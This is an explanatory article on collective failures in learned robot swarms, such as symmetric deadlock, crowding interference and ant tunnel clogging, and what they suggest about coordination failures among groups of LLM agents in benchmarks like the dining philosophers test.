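# Collective failures in learned robot swarms and what they tell us about groups of AI agents

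## Robot swarms, how they learn, and what counts as a collective failure

A robot swarm is a large group of robots that each act on what they sense nearby, without a central controller. Engineers took the idea from ants, termites and bees, which build mounds and carry prey without a leader. Researchers have since built swarms that gather in one place, search for objects and bring them home, or push a load together. Nearly all of this work has stayed in laboratories and simulators. In *Recent trends in robot learning and evolution for swarm robotics*, Kuckling (2023) knew of no real-world application yet.

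Swarms sometimes fail in ways that a robot working alone could not. These failures now interest people outside robotics because software companies have begun to run groups of AI agents built on large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots. Like swarm robots, these agents work from partial information, often alongside copies of themselves, and can spoil each other's work. The robot failures are older and in many cases easier to analyze, so they may help predict how groups of AI agents will fail.

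Şahin (2005), in *Swarm Robotics*, proposed the field's founding definition. A swarm consists of many physical, autonomous robots that are mostly alike, though most researchers would accept 10 to 20 robots as enough. Each robot is poor at the task by itself and can sense and communicate only over a short range. Designers may use a radio channel that reaches every robot to load a program onto the swarm, but not to coordinate the robots while they work. Şahin meant these criteria to measure how swarm-like a system is, and warned against using them as a checklist.

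Designers expected this arrangement to make swarms robust and scalable. A robust swarm keeps working, perhaps less well, when some robots break. Şahin gave four reasons to expect this: another robot can take over from a lost one, no single part is essential to coordination, simple machines break less often, and many sensors together pick a signal out of noise better than one does. Kuckling adds that a swarm by definition has no central controller, which would be a single point of failure. In a scalable swarm, the same program works for ten robots or a thousand. Local sensing should help with this, according to an encyclopedia article on swarm robotics from IRIDIA, an AI laboratory in Brussels, because each robot deals with about the same number of neighbours however large the swarm grows.

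Spare robots help only if a broken one doesn't interfere with the rest, and the number of neighbours stays constant only if the swarm spreads out as it grows. Early papers did not always discuss these conditions at length. Winfield, Harper and Nembrini's *Towards the Application of Swarm Intelligence in Safety Critical Systems* says that fault tolerance "comes for free" with the swarm approach. Winfield later co-wrote *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems* with Bjerknes, which challenged that assumption with experiments. More recent work, such as *Anticipating Degradation* (2025), credits swarms with only "a degree of innate robustness".

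### The goal belongs to the group, the program to the robot

The designer of a robot swarm wants a particular behavior from the group but can program only the individual robots. Each robot's program, called a controller, turns its sensor readings into actions. The controller can be a list of rules or a neural network. Either way, the designer has to guess what will happen when many robots running copies of it interact.

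Bjerknes and Winfield's swarm shows how much a group's behaviour can differ from the rules its robots follow. They wanted ten e-pucks, small wheeled robots common in research, to travel as a group to an infrared beacon. Each robot could detect whether the beacon's light reached it, but not where the light came from. A robot turns away from anything too close, and if 2.5 seconds pass without such a turn, it heads for its estimate of the group's centre. A robot in the beacon's light also keeps a slightly larger distance from its neighbours than a robot in shadow. No rule mentions going to the beacon, yet the group drifts there, because the robots at the front are in the light and block it from those behind. The effect needs at least five robots, so testing a single e-puck reveals almost nothing about whether the program works.

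### Three ways to get a controller

Bjerknes and Winfield wrote their rules by hand, which is still the most common method. The designer writes rules, watches the swarm, changes the rules and tries again. Kuckling says this method often works reasonably well but is slow, costly and dependent on the designer's skill. The IRIDIA article calls swarm design "more of an art than a science".

In artificial evolution, a computer does the trial and error. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* traces the idea to Alan Turing in the 1950s and dates the first experiments on autonomous robots to the early 1990s. The controller is typically a neural network, and a list of numbers called a genome sets the strength of its connections. A fitness function gives each genome a score, and the computer makes new genomes from the ones that score well.

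*Innate Motivation for Robot Swarms by Minimizing Surprise* (Kaiser and Hamann, 2024) gives enough detail to follow one pass through the loop. The swarm had 100 simulated agents on a square grid, each sensing whether 14 nearby cells were occupied. Each agent had two small networks, one to choose its next move and one to predict its sensor readings one step later. Evolution began with 50 genomes of random numbers.

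1. Evaluate. The computer copies one genome into all 100 agents, scatters them over the grid and runs them for 500 time steps. It does this ten times and keeps the lowest of the ten scores as the genome's fitness.
2. Select. Genomes with higher fitness get a proportionally better chance of producing offspring, and the best genome survives unchanged.
3. Mutate. Each number in an offspring's genome has a one in ten chance of shifting by a random amount, up to 0.4 in either direction.
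4. Repeat. The new generation goes back to the first step, for 100 generations. That comes to roughly 50,000 simulated runs.

The score in this experiment was the accuracy of the agents' predictions:

$$F = \frac{1}{TNR}\sum_{t}\sum_{n}\sum_{r}\bigl(1 - |p - s|\bigr)$$

Here *p* is what an agent predicted for a sensor and *s* is what the sensor then read. The formula averages over *T* time steps, *N* agents and *R* sensors, so that perfect prediction scores 1. Most projects instead score the task itself, for example by counting the objects that the robots bring home. Kaiser and Hamann avoided a task score partly because evolution may raise such a score in unintended ways. The loop is the same with either kind of score, and selection depends only on that score.

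When the agents in a group share one genome, the loop compares whole groups, so no agent gains by outdoing its neighbours. Sharing a genome is the usual practice in swarm robotics, but some experiments give each robot its own, and members of the same swarm can then become rivals.

Reinforcement learning, the third method, improves a controller from experience instead of breeding a population of them. The robot acts, a reward function returns a number, and the algorithm adjusts the controller to make actions that led to more reward more likely. Kuckling's examples range from four robots that learned to forage in 1997 to groups of up to ten that learned pursuit and meeting tasks in 2019. *Signaling and Social Learning in Swarms of Robots* (Cazenille, Toquebiau and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used version in which a central computer trains the controllers and each robot then runs its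 own independently. When a whole team earns the reward, the algorithm also has to work out which robot's actions earned it, a problem called credit assignment.

A learned swarm is one whose controllers come from evolution or reinforcement learning. Most of the learning happens in simulation, which is fast and wears out no hardware. However, controllers often do worse on real robots than in simulation, a problem known as the reality gap.

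### Faults in a robot and failures of a swarm

A collective failure arises from how the members of a group interact and would not appear in one member alone, whereas a fault occurs in a single robot. Winfield, Harper and Nembrini studied how faults affect a simulated swarm of 30 robots that surrounds an object, as a real swarm might surround a chemical spill. They listed six faults, from a dead motor to a total loss of power, and asked what each would do to five behaviours of the swarm. Half of the 30 combinations had no effect on the swarm. Total loss of power is the most serious fault for a single robot, but it was the least serious for the swarm because the other robots steer around the dead one.

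Conversely, a group can fail even when every robot works exactly as its designer intended. In intermediate cases, a fault in one robot starts the trouble and the responses of healthy robots spread it. These also count as collective failures, because the healthy robots have no fault to repair. Checking whether a failure is collective requires finding where its cause lies. Removing the other robots is a poor test because it may also remove the task, as it does for a lone e-puck and its beacon.

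It can even be hard to say whether a swarm has failed. Winfield and colleagues give the example of robots that push scattered objects into a pile. The robots cannot tell when they have finished, and if left running they may take the pile apart and rebuild it elsewhere. Whether that is a failure depends on what the designer asked for, so a claim of failure needs to state the goal.

Some of the best-documented collective failures, including Bjerknes and Winfield's, come from swarms with hand-written controllers. These failures are still relevant to learned swarms. If robots fail because they share a narrow space, or because each sees only its neighbours, then evolved robots in the same conditions face the same hazard. The cause is also easier to find with hand-written rules, since a reader can trace which rule fired, whereas an evolved neural network is close to a black box. However, we can't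 tell from these cases whether learning would have found a way around the problem. It might have, if the problem occurred during training and lowered the swarm's score.

### Groups of LLM agents

A language model by itself returns text in reply to text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, defines an LLM agent as a language model that surrounding software runs in a loop. The model plans a step, acts through tools such as a web browser or a code editor, observes the result and plans again. Two or more agents form a multi-agent system if one can affect what another does or knows, for example by sending it a message or editing a file they share.

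Developers group these agents in two main ways. In one, an orchestrator creates other agents, assigns each a part of the work and collects the results. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) gives the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which delegates subtasks to subagents. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found this pattern in regular use only in programming; elsewhere, deliberately connected agents were rare. In the other arrangement, agents work as equals. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat each other like tools, with a clear request and a clear answer, but have trouble when they meet as long-lived peers with no clear hierarchy.

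Robotics has the same divide. *Facultative Swarming* (Zhou and Hunt, 2026) contrasts swarms with centrally planned teams, such as the hundreds of warehouse robots that one planner can route. It proposes hybrids that follow a central plan while communication is good and switch to swarm behaviour when it is not. An orchestrator and its subagents are more like the warehouse robots than a swarm, so lessons from swarms should apply more readily to agents that work as equals.

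Developers apply the word "swarm" freely to LLM systems, so the name alone doesn't show that a system works like a robot swarm. Rahman, Schranz and Hayat (2025), in *LLM-Powered Swarms*, rebuilt a classic simulation of flocking birds with OpenAI's Swarm software. They gave each rule of movement its own prompt, so each LLM "agent" represented a rule rather than a bird. With only three birds and five time steps, 30 trials took 1,054 seconds, compared with 3.5 seconds for ordinary code. *Benchmarking LLMs' Swarm intelligence* (2025) comes closer to the original idea by placing LLM agents on a grid where they can sense only their surroundings and communicate little with each other. Cazenille and colleagues would count even very capable machines as a swarm, including robots that could talk, if each could sense and act only in its immediate environment.

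### When a robot failure anticipates an LLM failure

A failure among LLM agents is a counterpart of a robot failure if the two have the same kind of cause, but a similar outcome is not enough. Suppose two robots stop at a doorway because each waits for the other to go first. If two LLM agents stop work on a shared program because each is waiting for a file from the other, their failure is a counterpart of the robots' failure. If they stop because a server crashed, it is not.

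Reid and colleagues supply terms that make this more exact. A risk factor is a condition that makes a failure more likely, and it produces the failure through some mechanism. A robot failure anticipates an LLM failure if the same kind of condition leads to both through the same mechanism. The case is stronger if the same kind of fix works on both, provided the fix interrupts the supposed mechanism and so tests the cause. Reid and colleagues note that one control can address several failures. Rebooting everything, for example, might clear the doorway and revive the server without explaining either failure. If nobody has looked for the cause among LLM agents or tried the fix on them, the comparison is only a hypothesis.

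Robots and LLM agents differ in ways that could undermine any such comparison. Robots take up room, collide and run down their batteries, while LLM agents compete for things like files and computing time. LLM agents also communicate in ordinary language, whereas Winfield and colleagues' robots broadcast little more than "I am here" and a list of their neighbours.

Robot swarms and groups of LLM agents often consist of copies. Swarm robots usually run the same small controller. LLM agents may all run on one large model, sharing its weights (the numbers set by training), or on several different models. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) distinguishes these as homogeneous and heterogeneous systems. Agents on the same model differ only in the text they have received so far and in the software around them.

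Robot swarms and groups of language models also differ in what they start with. Kaiser and Hamann's controllers began as random numbers, and selection on a single score shaped everything they later did. Before a language model is placed in a group, it has already been trained on a vast amount of human writing, including a good deal about how people take turns and divide up work. Training agents to work together is a separate step, and in August 2025 Epoch AI observed that many multi-agent systems still relied on elaborate prompts instead.

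## Robots that stop because each waits for another

Robots that share a floor need a rule for avoiding collisions, but that rule can leave them stuck permanently. For example, two robots meet head-on, each stops to avoid a collision, and neither moves again because the other is in its way. Computer scientists call it a deadlock when each member of a group waits for another and none can proceed. The failure is collective because both robots work as their designer intended, and either would reach its goal if the other were absent.

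### How a safety rule stops two robots

Grover, Liu and Sycara, in *Why Does Symmetry Cause Deadlocks?*, worked out how this happens under one well-studied rule. Each robot first computes the velocity it would choose if it were alone, which points straight at its goal and grows with the distance left to travel. It then picks the safe velocity closest to that one. In symbols, robot *i* solves

$$u_i^* = \arg\min_{u_i}\ \|u_i-\hat u_i\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad (p_j-p_i)^{T}u_i \le \frac{\gamma}{4}\bigl(\|p_i-p_j\|^2-D_s^2\bigr)\ \text{ for every other robot } j$$

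Here *p* is a robot's position, *û* is its desired velocity, and *D*<sub>s</sub> is the smallest distance allowed between two robots. The designer sets the constant *γ*. The left side of the condition grows with the speed at which robot *i* approaches robot *j*, and the right side is the upper limit on the left. This limit is high when the robots are far apart and falls to zero as the gap shrinks to *D*<sub>s</sub>.

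The rule guarantees that robots never collide, but not that they reach their goals, because safety is a hard constraint and progress toward the goal is only a preference. A robot that hasn't reached its goal is in deadlock when its desired velocity is nonzero but its chosen velocity *u*\* is zero, because standing still is the best safe option.

Grover and colleagues proved that two robots always end up in this state if they and their goals lie on one line and each robot's goal is beyond the other robot. The encounter has three phases.

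1. The robots are far apart. The limit restrains neither of them, and each heads straight for its goal.
2. The limit begins to restrain the robot that wants to move faster. It slows down, while the other still moves at the speed it wants.
3. The limit restrains both. From then on the gap *D* between them follows

$$\frac{dD}{dt} = -\gamma\,\frac{D^2-D_s^2}{2D}, \qquad D(t)=\sqrt{\bigl(D_0^2-D_s^2\bigr)e^{-\gamma t}+D_s^2}$$

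where *D*<sub>0</sub> is the gap at the start of the third phase and *t* is the time since then. Suppose the minimum distance is 1 metre, *γ* is 1 per second and the third phase starts with a gap of 3 metres. Five seconds later the gap is about 1.03 metres. The robots creep toward the minimum distance and stop there, short of their goals.

A step to one side would let the robots pass each other, but the calculation never produces one. Each robot's desired velocity points along the line between them, and the limit only reduces the part of a velocity that points at the other robot, so neither robot ever moves sideways.

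The proof holds even if one robot responds more vigorously than the other or starts nearer its goal. These differences affect when the first two phases end, but they drop out of the equation for the third. The deadlock comes from symmetry in the layout of starting points and goals, so a difference between the robots helps only if it sends one of them off the line. Grover and colleagues proved a similar result for three identical robots that start at the corners of an equilateral triangle with their goals straight across the centre. In their simulations, larger groups also deadlocked, some without any such symmetry.

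*The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock*, a longer paper by the same team (Grover, Liu and Sycara), describes deadlock as a balance of forces. Each robot's goal pulls on it, and neighbours at exactly the minimum distance push back just as hard. The number of arrangements in which a whole group can lock grows very fast with the size of the group. If the count distinguishes which robot stands where, there is one arrangement for two robots, four for three and 18 for four. The paper's lower bound for *N* robots is ½(*N* + 1)(*N* − 1)!, which is nearly two million for ten robots.

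Grover and colleagues found the two-robot deadlock hard to reproduce on real robots. They used Kheperas, which are small wheeled laboratory robots, and two of them deadlocked only if they started in perfect alignment. Sensor noise made this difficult to arrange, so the team tested its remedy by treating the starting positions as a deadlock. A group of three Kheperas did deadlock, and a person had to free them.

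### Learned controllers can stall too

Grover and colleagues' robots followed hand-written rules. *A model-based framework for learning transparent swarm behaviors* (Coppola, Guo and colleagues, 2021) examines whether a learned swarm could also stall. Each robot's controller is a table that people can inspect, which gives the probability of each action for each possible sensor reading. The researchers also used 500 simulated runs to estimate how the readings change when a robot acts and when it does nothing.

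Coppola and colleagues call a reading static if a robot with that reading never does anything to change it. If every robot has a static reading, the swarm has stopped. This check takes little computation because it starts from at most 30 readings per robot rather than from the enormous number of possible swarm arrangements. They count a stopped swarm as deadlocked only if some robot's reading falls outside a set of "desired" readings, which a neural network has linked to good performance by the whole group.

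In one task the robots had to gather in as few clusters as possible. Each could count up to seven neighbours within its range, and chose between moving at random and staying still. Under the learned controller, a robot stayed still whenever it counted one to four neighbours, so it stopped as soon as it found one companion. Once every robot had one to four neighbours, none would move to join the clusters together. Coppola and colleagues also evolved a controller in the ordinary way, which behaved much the same and averaged about three robots per cluster. They attribute this to the 200-second limit on each simulated run, which favours small clusters that form quickly.

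These small clusters are not deadlocks by the paper's definition, because having any neighbour is a desired reading. They are still a failure if the designer wanted one large cluster. Each robot reaches its local version of the goal long before the group forms a single cluster.

The analysis found one true deadlock, in a foraging task. Robots at a nest decided whether to go out for food based on how much the nest's store had grown or shrunk since they last checked. Seven of the 30 readings were static, but most were harmless because the store keeps changing as robots eat and others bring food home. The exception was the reading for the steepest loss. If every robot has that reading at once, they all stay in the nest, each in effect waiting for another to bring food, and the swarm does not recover.

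A variant of the gathering task is closer to Grover and colleagues' work. Its robots could not choose to stop, because their software always commanded them to drive forward at half a metre per second. Under the learned controller, many still came to rest by pressing toward each other until the push from collision avoidance cancelled the forward command. The same balance of forces holds robots in deadlock, but here it helped them do the task.

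To prevent static readings, Coppola and colleagues suggest giving every action at least a small probability in every situation. A robot then always has some chance of moving on, though nobody can say how soon. All of these results come from simulation, and none of the tasks involved robots trying to pass one another, so the results do not show how often learned controllers would deadlock in traffic.

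### Driverless taxis in San Francisco

Robot vehicles have also got stuck on public streets. In December 2025, three of Waymo's driverless taxis blocked one another on a street in San Francisco. This resembled a deadlock, but without the cars' logs an outsider can't tell whether each was waiting for another to move. Later that month, a power cut put out traffic lights in parts of the city, and Waymo cars stopped at dark junctions and held up traffic. Waymo said its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff, and so many requests came in at once that the answers were delayed.

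Those cars were waiting more for people than for each other. A taxi fleet is also not a swarm in Şahin's sense, because the cars carry detailed maps and can call on a central service. That service became a bottleneck during the power cut.

### What the robot fixes guarantee

The simplest fix is a small random push, which often works. In the head-on case, almost any push will do because it moves a robot off the line. However, Grover and colleagues point out that the controller that caused the deadlock then takes over again and may lead the robots back into it. A push can also bring two robots too close together.

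An ordering rule tells robots in advance how to settle a conflict. One such rule works like a traffic law. Robots that detect they are close to deadlock each pass on the right, which supplies the missing sideways step. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Deadlock Avoidance for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via CBF-inspired Risk Measurement*, object that the rule's chain of if-then conditions makes the system less efficient. Another kind of rule gives some robots priority over others. Grover and colleagues cite 2007 work by Duhaut and colleagues that combined priorities with random moves. It also showed that robots cannot avoid deadlock unless they share some information about the overall situation, which is difficult for swarms because they rely on local sensing.

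Grover and colleagues prefer to let the deadlock happen and then undo it. Their robots work like traffic at a temporary roundabout:

1. Each robot runs the usual safety rule and watches for a velocity near zero while it is still far from its goal.
2. When the robots detect a deadlock, they circle around their common centre, exactly the minimum distance apart, until they have swapped sides.
3. Each then drives straight to its goal, which now lies away from the others.

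The paper proves that two robots following these steps stay safe, do not fall back into deadlock and reach their goals. It extends the proof to three robots, but only for the triangular deadlock, the one that occurred in the team's tests. The problem remained open for four or more robots because the number of possible deadlocked arrangements grows quickly.

Zhang and colleagues try to steer robots away before they lock. Earlier methods of this kind interfered with the robots from the start of a run, even when no deadlock threatened. In the new method each robot computes a risk score *R* from how close the others are and how fast they approach, and turns it into a switch between 0 and 1:

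$$\zeta = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t(R-c)}}$$

The designer chooses the constants *t* and *c*. When the switch is near 0, the robot simply pursues its goal. As the switch rises toward 1, the controller rotates the robot's apparent goal and adds a condition that keeps the pull of the goal from lining up with the push from a neighbour. This prevents deadlock, which requires that alignment. The method is not restricted to three robots, but the risk score assumes that each robot takes account of the position and velocity of every other, which robots with short-range sensors could not do in a large swarm.

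### Five philosophers and five forks

LLM agents can block each other when they need something that only one of them may hold at a time, such as the file locks that coding agents use. The standard model of this is the dining philosophers problem, which the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra formulated in 1965. Philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs the forks on both sides to eat. If they all pick up their left forks at the same time, no forks are left on the table and nobody can eat.

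*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) turns the dining philosophers problem into a test for LLMs, with copies of one model playing all the philosophers. At each step, a philosopher may grab the left fork, grab the right fork, release its forks or wait. If two reach for the same fork at once, the one with the lower number gets it. A philosopher with both forks eats at the end of the step and then puts them down. Each game, or episode, lasts up to 30 steps.

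One remedy in the test is a parity rule, under which even-numbered philosophers take the right fork first and odd-numbered ones take the left fork first. The table shows the first two steps for five philosophers seated in a circle and numbered 0 to 4, with the next number always to the right. Without the rule, all five take the left fork first.

| Philosopher | No rule, step 1 | No rule, step 2 | Parity rule, step 1 | Parity rule, step 2 |
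|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | takes left | finds right taken | takes right | finds left taken |
| 1 | takes left | finds right taken | loses left to 0 | waits |
| 2 | takes left | finds right taken | takes right | takes left and eats |
| 3 | takes left | finds right taken | loses left to 2 | waits |
| 4 | takes left | finds right taken | takes right | takes left and eats |

Without the rule, the philosophers deadlock in the first step. They could release their forks, but if they all do so together and then all grab again, they deadlock again. Computer scientists call this a livelock, in which the members keep acting but make no progress. Under the parity rule, two philosophers have eaten by the end of the second step. The rule works because philosophers 0 and 1 both reach first for the fork between them. One of them must end up with no fork, so the five philosophers can never each hold one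 fork at the same time.

### How often the language models locked up

Hasan and BusiReddyGari tested five LLMs and a baseline that chose legal actions at random. The prompt included the name of the dining philosophers problem and an instruction to avoid deadlock, but no method for doing so. The agents could not exchange messages. The table shows the share of five-philosopher episodes that ended in deadlock.

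| Agent | Episodes in each mode | All act at once | One acts at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 76.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90% | 0% |
| Random actions | 30 | 13.3% | 0% |

When all players acted at once, every LLM deadlocked more often than random players. The differences are uncertain because there were so few episodes. The 95% interval for GPT-5.2 is 11% to 47%, which overlaps the 5% to 30% interval for random play. Random players rarely deadlock because they rarely all reach the same way. But they still served fewer meals, 0.30 per time step compared with about 0.45 each for GPT-5.2, Claude and Grok.

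Acting one at a time removed the problem for three of the LLMs but not for Claude or Grok. In Claude's deadlocked episodes, about 36% of its actions were to wait, compared with 11% for Gemini in the same mode. Claude's philosophers alternated between waiting and useless grabs until time ran out, and none of them held two forks or let go of one. These standstills differ from the classic deadlock, in which everyone in the circle holds one fork.

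These runs count as deadlocks because of a timeout rule, which the paper describes in two ways. Under the stricter description, an episode counts as a deadlock unless every philosopher reaches a target number of meals. The runs can't have been scored that way, because GPT-5.2 averaged about 3.5 meals per episode in this mode, too few for all five philosophers to eat, and recorded no deadlocks. The looser description, which defines a deadlock as an episode without progress, fits better.

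### Which changes unlocked Gemini

The authors then kept to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had locked most often, and changed the conditions while all philosophers acted at once.

Letting the agents talk helped only when they exchanged several rounds of messages. With one round before each action, Gemini still deadlocked in 86.7% of 30 episodes. With three rounds it deadlocked in none of 20, and with five rounds in one of 20. A single round has the same flaw as the game itself, because all the agents announce their plans at the same moment and none can adjust to the others' plans. Later rounds let some agents change their plans. The agents did what they had announced 76% of the time. The extra talk required four to five times as many calls to the model.

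A simpler fix was to add a paragraph to the prompt. Gemini agents never deadlocked in 20 episodes with the parity rule, or in 20 with advice to wait a random one or two turns before grabbing. The parity rule yielded 0.73 meals per time step, compared with 0.28 for random waiting. But the parity rule shared the meals unevenly, scoring 0.41 on a scale where 1 means that everyone eats equally often. Asking agents to predict what their neighbours would do, without giving them a rule, cut deadlock to 5%. Leaving the goal out of the prompt raised it to 100%. Showing the agents the last three or five time steps made no detectable difference.

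The larger group also deadlocked less often. With ten philosophers instead of five, the deadlock rate fell to 10% for Gemini, from 76.7% to 16.7% for Llama, and to zero for random play, in 30 episodes each. Hasan and BusiReddyGari explain that the deadlocked arrangement is only one of many possible at a bigger table. This assumes that the copies of a model do not all act alike, since ten philosophers who always took the left fork would deadlock as surely as five. Robots that share a floor tend to deadlock more often in larger groups, because each extra robot takes up room.

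The paper concludes that the protocol, not the model's capability, determines whether agents deadlock. The Gemini results support the claim about the protocol, although zero deadlocks in 20 episodes is compatible with a true rate of up to 16%. The claim about capability goes too far, because deadlock rates ranged from 25% to 90% across models under the same protocol, and nobody tried the successful prompts on the other four models.

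The comparison with robots still holds up well. In both cases, members that follow the same rule from symmetrical positions block one another, and the standstill ends when a fix makes neighbours act differently at the point of conflict. This similarity in cause and remedy has so far been shown only for one model on a textbook puzzle.

### Newer models and checked protocols

All five of these LLMs have since been superseded. *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) reports a later version of the test on newer models. With five philosophers and 30 episodes per model, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2 deadlocked in 10% of episodes, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 30% and GPT-5.4 in 53.3%. These rates are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the philosophers took turns in a shuffled order and each episode lasted only five rounds.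 They do show that taking turns is not enough to prevent deadlock. If each philosopher picks up the left fork on their first turn, all five hold one fork by the end of the first round.

The new test also suggests that deadlock is less common at larger tables. GPT-5.4's average score rose from 0.454 with five philosophers to 0.965 with fifteen, and most of that score came from avoiding deadlock. But a group can avoid deadlock without making progress. Mistral-Small 24B, a smaller model, deadlocked in only 16.7% of episodes but never served a meal.

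In the same study, Hasan and BusiReddyGari tried to reduce deadlock with reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-14B, another small model, on the game, with a reward for avoiding deadlock and a smaller one for meals. It deadlocked in 86.7% of episodes before training and 90% afterwards. This was a single run of 16 training steps, so it is weak evidence about what longer training could do.

Agents can sometimes settle a conflict without talking. *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026) studied agents that had to divide a set of goals among themselves, and recorded 8,511 conflicts, most of them between two agents that wanted the same goal. In the first round, five of the seven models reached agreement on more than 90% of their conflicts, while two Llama models did so on 70.7% and 60.6%. A random draw had to settle 9.3% and 16.3% of the Llama models' conflicts. The draw breaks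 deadlocks, as the random push does among robots, but it also produces a definite winner.

A more thorough approach is to check the agents' rules before anyone runs them. In *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), an LLM wrote a protocol for a group of agents that set who may hold what, who may message whom, and in which order. A program called a model checker then searched every possible sequence of events, within set bounds on the number of waiting messages, for deadlocks and other faults. When it found a fault, it returned the exact sequence that caused it, and the LLM repaired the protocol, for instance by making all agents take shared resources in the same order. All 48 test tasks eventually passed, 62.5% of them on the first attempt and the rest within four repairs.

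The tasks included the dining philosophers problem with three to seven agents, and the LLM's first protocol passed at every size. Writing rules for all the agents seems to be easier for an LLM than acting as one of them, where success depends on what the other copies of the LLM choose.

A proof about a protocol holds only for agents that follow it. In paired runs by Xia and colleagues, checked protocols cut the share ending in deadlock or livelock from 31.1% to 14.1%. They also ran software that blocked any message or lock the protocol didn't allow. In a separate comparison, 8.8% of runs with that safeguard still deadlocked, because the agents took permitted steps in the wrong order.

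## Robots that get in each other's way as their number grows

Robots can slow each other down considerably without ever getting stuck. When two foraging robots meet on the way home, each stops, turns and drives around the other, which takes a few seconds. Such meetings are rare in a small group, but they become more frequent as the group grows, so each robot spends more of its time avoiding others and less of it carrying objects. Roboticists call this interference. Output per robot falls as robots join, and past some group size total output falls too.

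The failure is collective because it never happens to a robot working alone. *Mathematical Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems* describes the extreme case, an arena so crowded that the robots spend all their time avoiding each other and bring home no objects. A swarm scales well only if its robots can spread out as their number grows, and foraging robots can't, because they all return to the same home.

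### Why total output peaks

*Mathematical model of foraging in a group of robots* (Lerman and Galstyan, 2002) treats interference as time robots spend avoiding each other. Each robot is either searching, carrying an object home or avoiding another robot, and equations track how many robots are doing each. When the robots only had to pick up objects, total output kept rising as the group grew. When they also had to deliver the objects to one home, total output peaked at a certain group size and then fell.

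The version in *Mathematical Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems* shows how the trip home stretches as the group grows:

$$\tau_h = \tau_0\,(1 + \alpha\,\tau N)$$

Here *τ*<sub>0</sub> is the time the trip home takes without collisions (16 seconds in the paper), *τ* is the time one avoidance manoeuvre takes (3 seconds), *N* is the number of robots, and *α* is the rate at which a robot heading home meets each of the others (0.08 per second). With five robots the trip takes about 35 seconds, and with ten it takes 54. The paper sets the meeting rate twice as high for robots heading home as for searching robots, because experiments had shown that the arena is most crowded around the home.

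Hamann (2012), in *Towards Swarm Calculus*, proposed a simpler model that ignores individual meetings and describes only the total output Π of *N* robots in a fixed area:

$$\Pi(N) = a\,N^{b}\,e^{cN}, \qquad b>0,\ c<0$$

The term *N*<sup>b</sup> stands for what the group could achieve if its members never obstructed each other. If *b* is 1, twice as many robots do twice the work, and a higher value describes robots that help each other. The exponential term is the share of that work that survives interference. Total output peaks where its derivative is zero:

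$$\frac{d\Pi}{dN} = \Pi\left(\frac{b}{N}+c\right)=0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad N^{*} = -\frac{b}{c}$$

To illustrate the pattern with invented numbers, suppose that a robot would bring home 10 objects an hour without interference, *b* is 1 and *c* is −0.1.

| Robots | Objects per robot per hour | Total per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 5 | 6.1 | 30.3 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 36.8 |
| 15 | 2.2 | 33.5 |
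| 20 | 1.4 | 27.1 |
| 40 | 0.2 | 7.3 |

The best group size is 1 ÷ 0.1, or ten robots. The formula includes a little interference even for a lone robot, but this doesn't affect the argument. The tenth robot brings home 3.7 objects an hour but reduces the other nine robots' combined total by 3.5, so the group gains only 0.2. An eleventh would bring home 3.3 and reduce the others' total by 3.5, so the group would collect less, even though the eleventh robot would seem useful to anyone who counted only what it carried.

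Hamann fitted the curve to Lerman and Galstyan's foraging data and to other swarm tasks, including the swarm that drifts toward a beacon. The fit to the total foraging output also roughly matched the shape of the decline in output per robot. But a curve this flexible can match many graphs with a single peak, and Hamann chose the exponential mainly because it fitted best, so the formula describes the peak better than it explains it. Models that count meetings do explain the peak. *Characterizing The Limits of Linear Modeling of Non-Linear Swarm Behaviors* (2021) found that one such model agreed closely with experiments on large swarms at constant density, but was less accurate when the objects were spread unevenly.

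Better coordination changes the group size at which productivity peaks. Rosenfeld, Kaminka and Kraus compared groups of robots that used different coordination methods and found that productivity started to drop at a different group size for each method. Groups that lost more time to interference produced less. Østergaard and colleagues, whom Hamann quotes, had concluded that a designer can shift the peak and change the slopes on either side but can't change the general shape of the curve.

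### Ants and robots that dig faster when some of them rest

A narrow tunnel is an extreme case of a shared workplace. Aguilar, Monaenkova and colleagues studied how fire ants dig tunnels barely wide enough for two ants to pass, then tested the ants' habits in robots (*Collective clog control*, *Science*, 2018).

The team gave groups of 30 ants a container of damp glass beads, painted the ants so that a camera could tell them apart, and watched for 48 hours. Between 22% and 31% of the ants, depending on the moisture, never entered the tunnel. The rest shared the work very unevenly. Their Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, was 0.75, where 0 means that all ants work equally and 1 means that one ant does everything. In the first three hours, ants also turned back without a load on about a fifth to a quarter of their trips, often because other ants were crowding the digging face.

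The idle ants were able to work. Aguilar, Monaenkova and colleagues (2018) removed the five busiest diggers from each of three groups, and the tunnels grew about as fast per ant as before (*Supplementary Materials for Collective clog control*). The ants that became the busiest after the removal accounted for 74% of sightings in the tunnel, up from 10% before.

Ants might rest for other reasons, so these observations don't show that idleness speeds up digging. The team therefore simulated 30 ants in a tunnel two ants wide and used artificial evolution to set how likely each ant was to go back in after dropping its load, selecting for the digging rate of the whole group. Whether workloads started out equal or highly unequal, the simulated ants evolved an unequal division of labour within a few generations, similar to that of the real ants. The division of labour mattered less in wider simulated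 tunnels.

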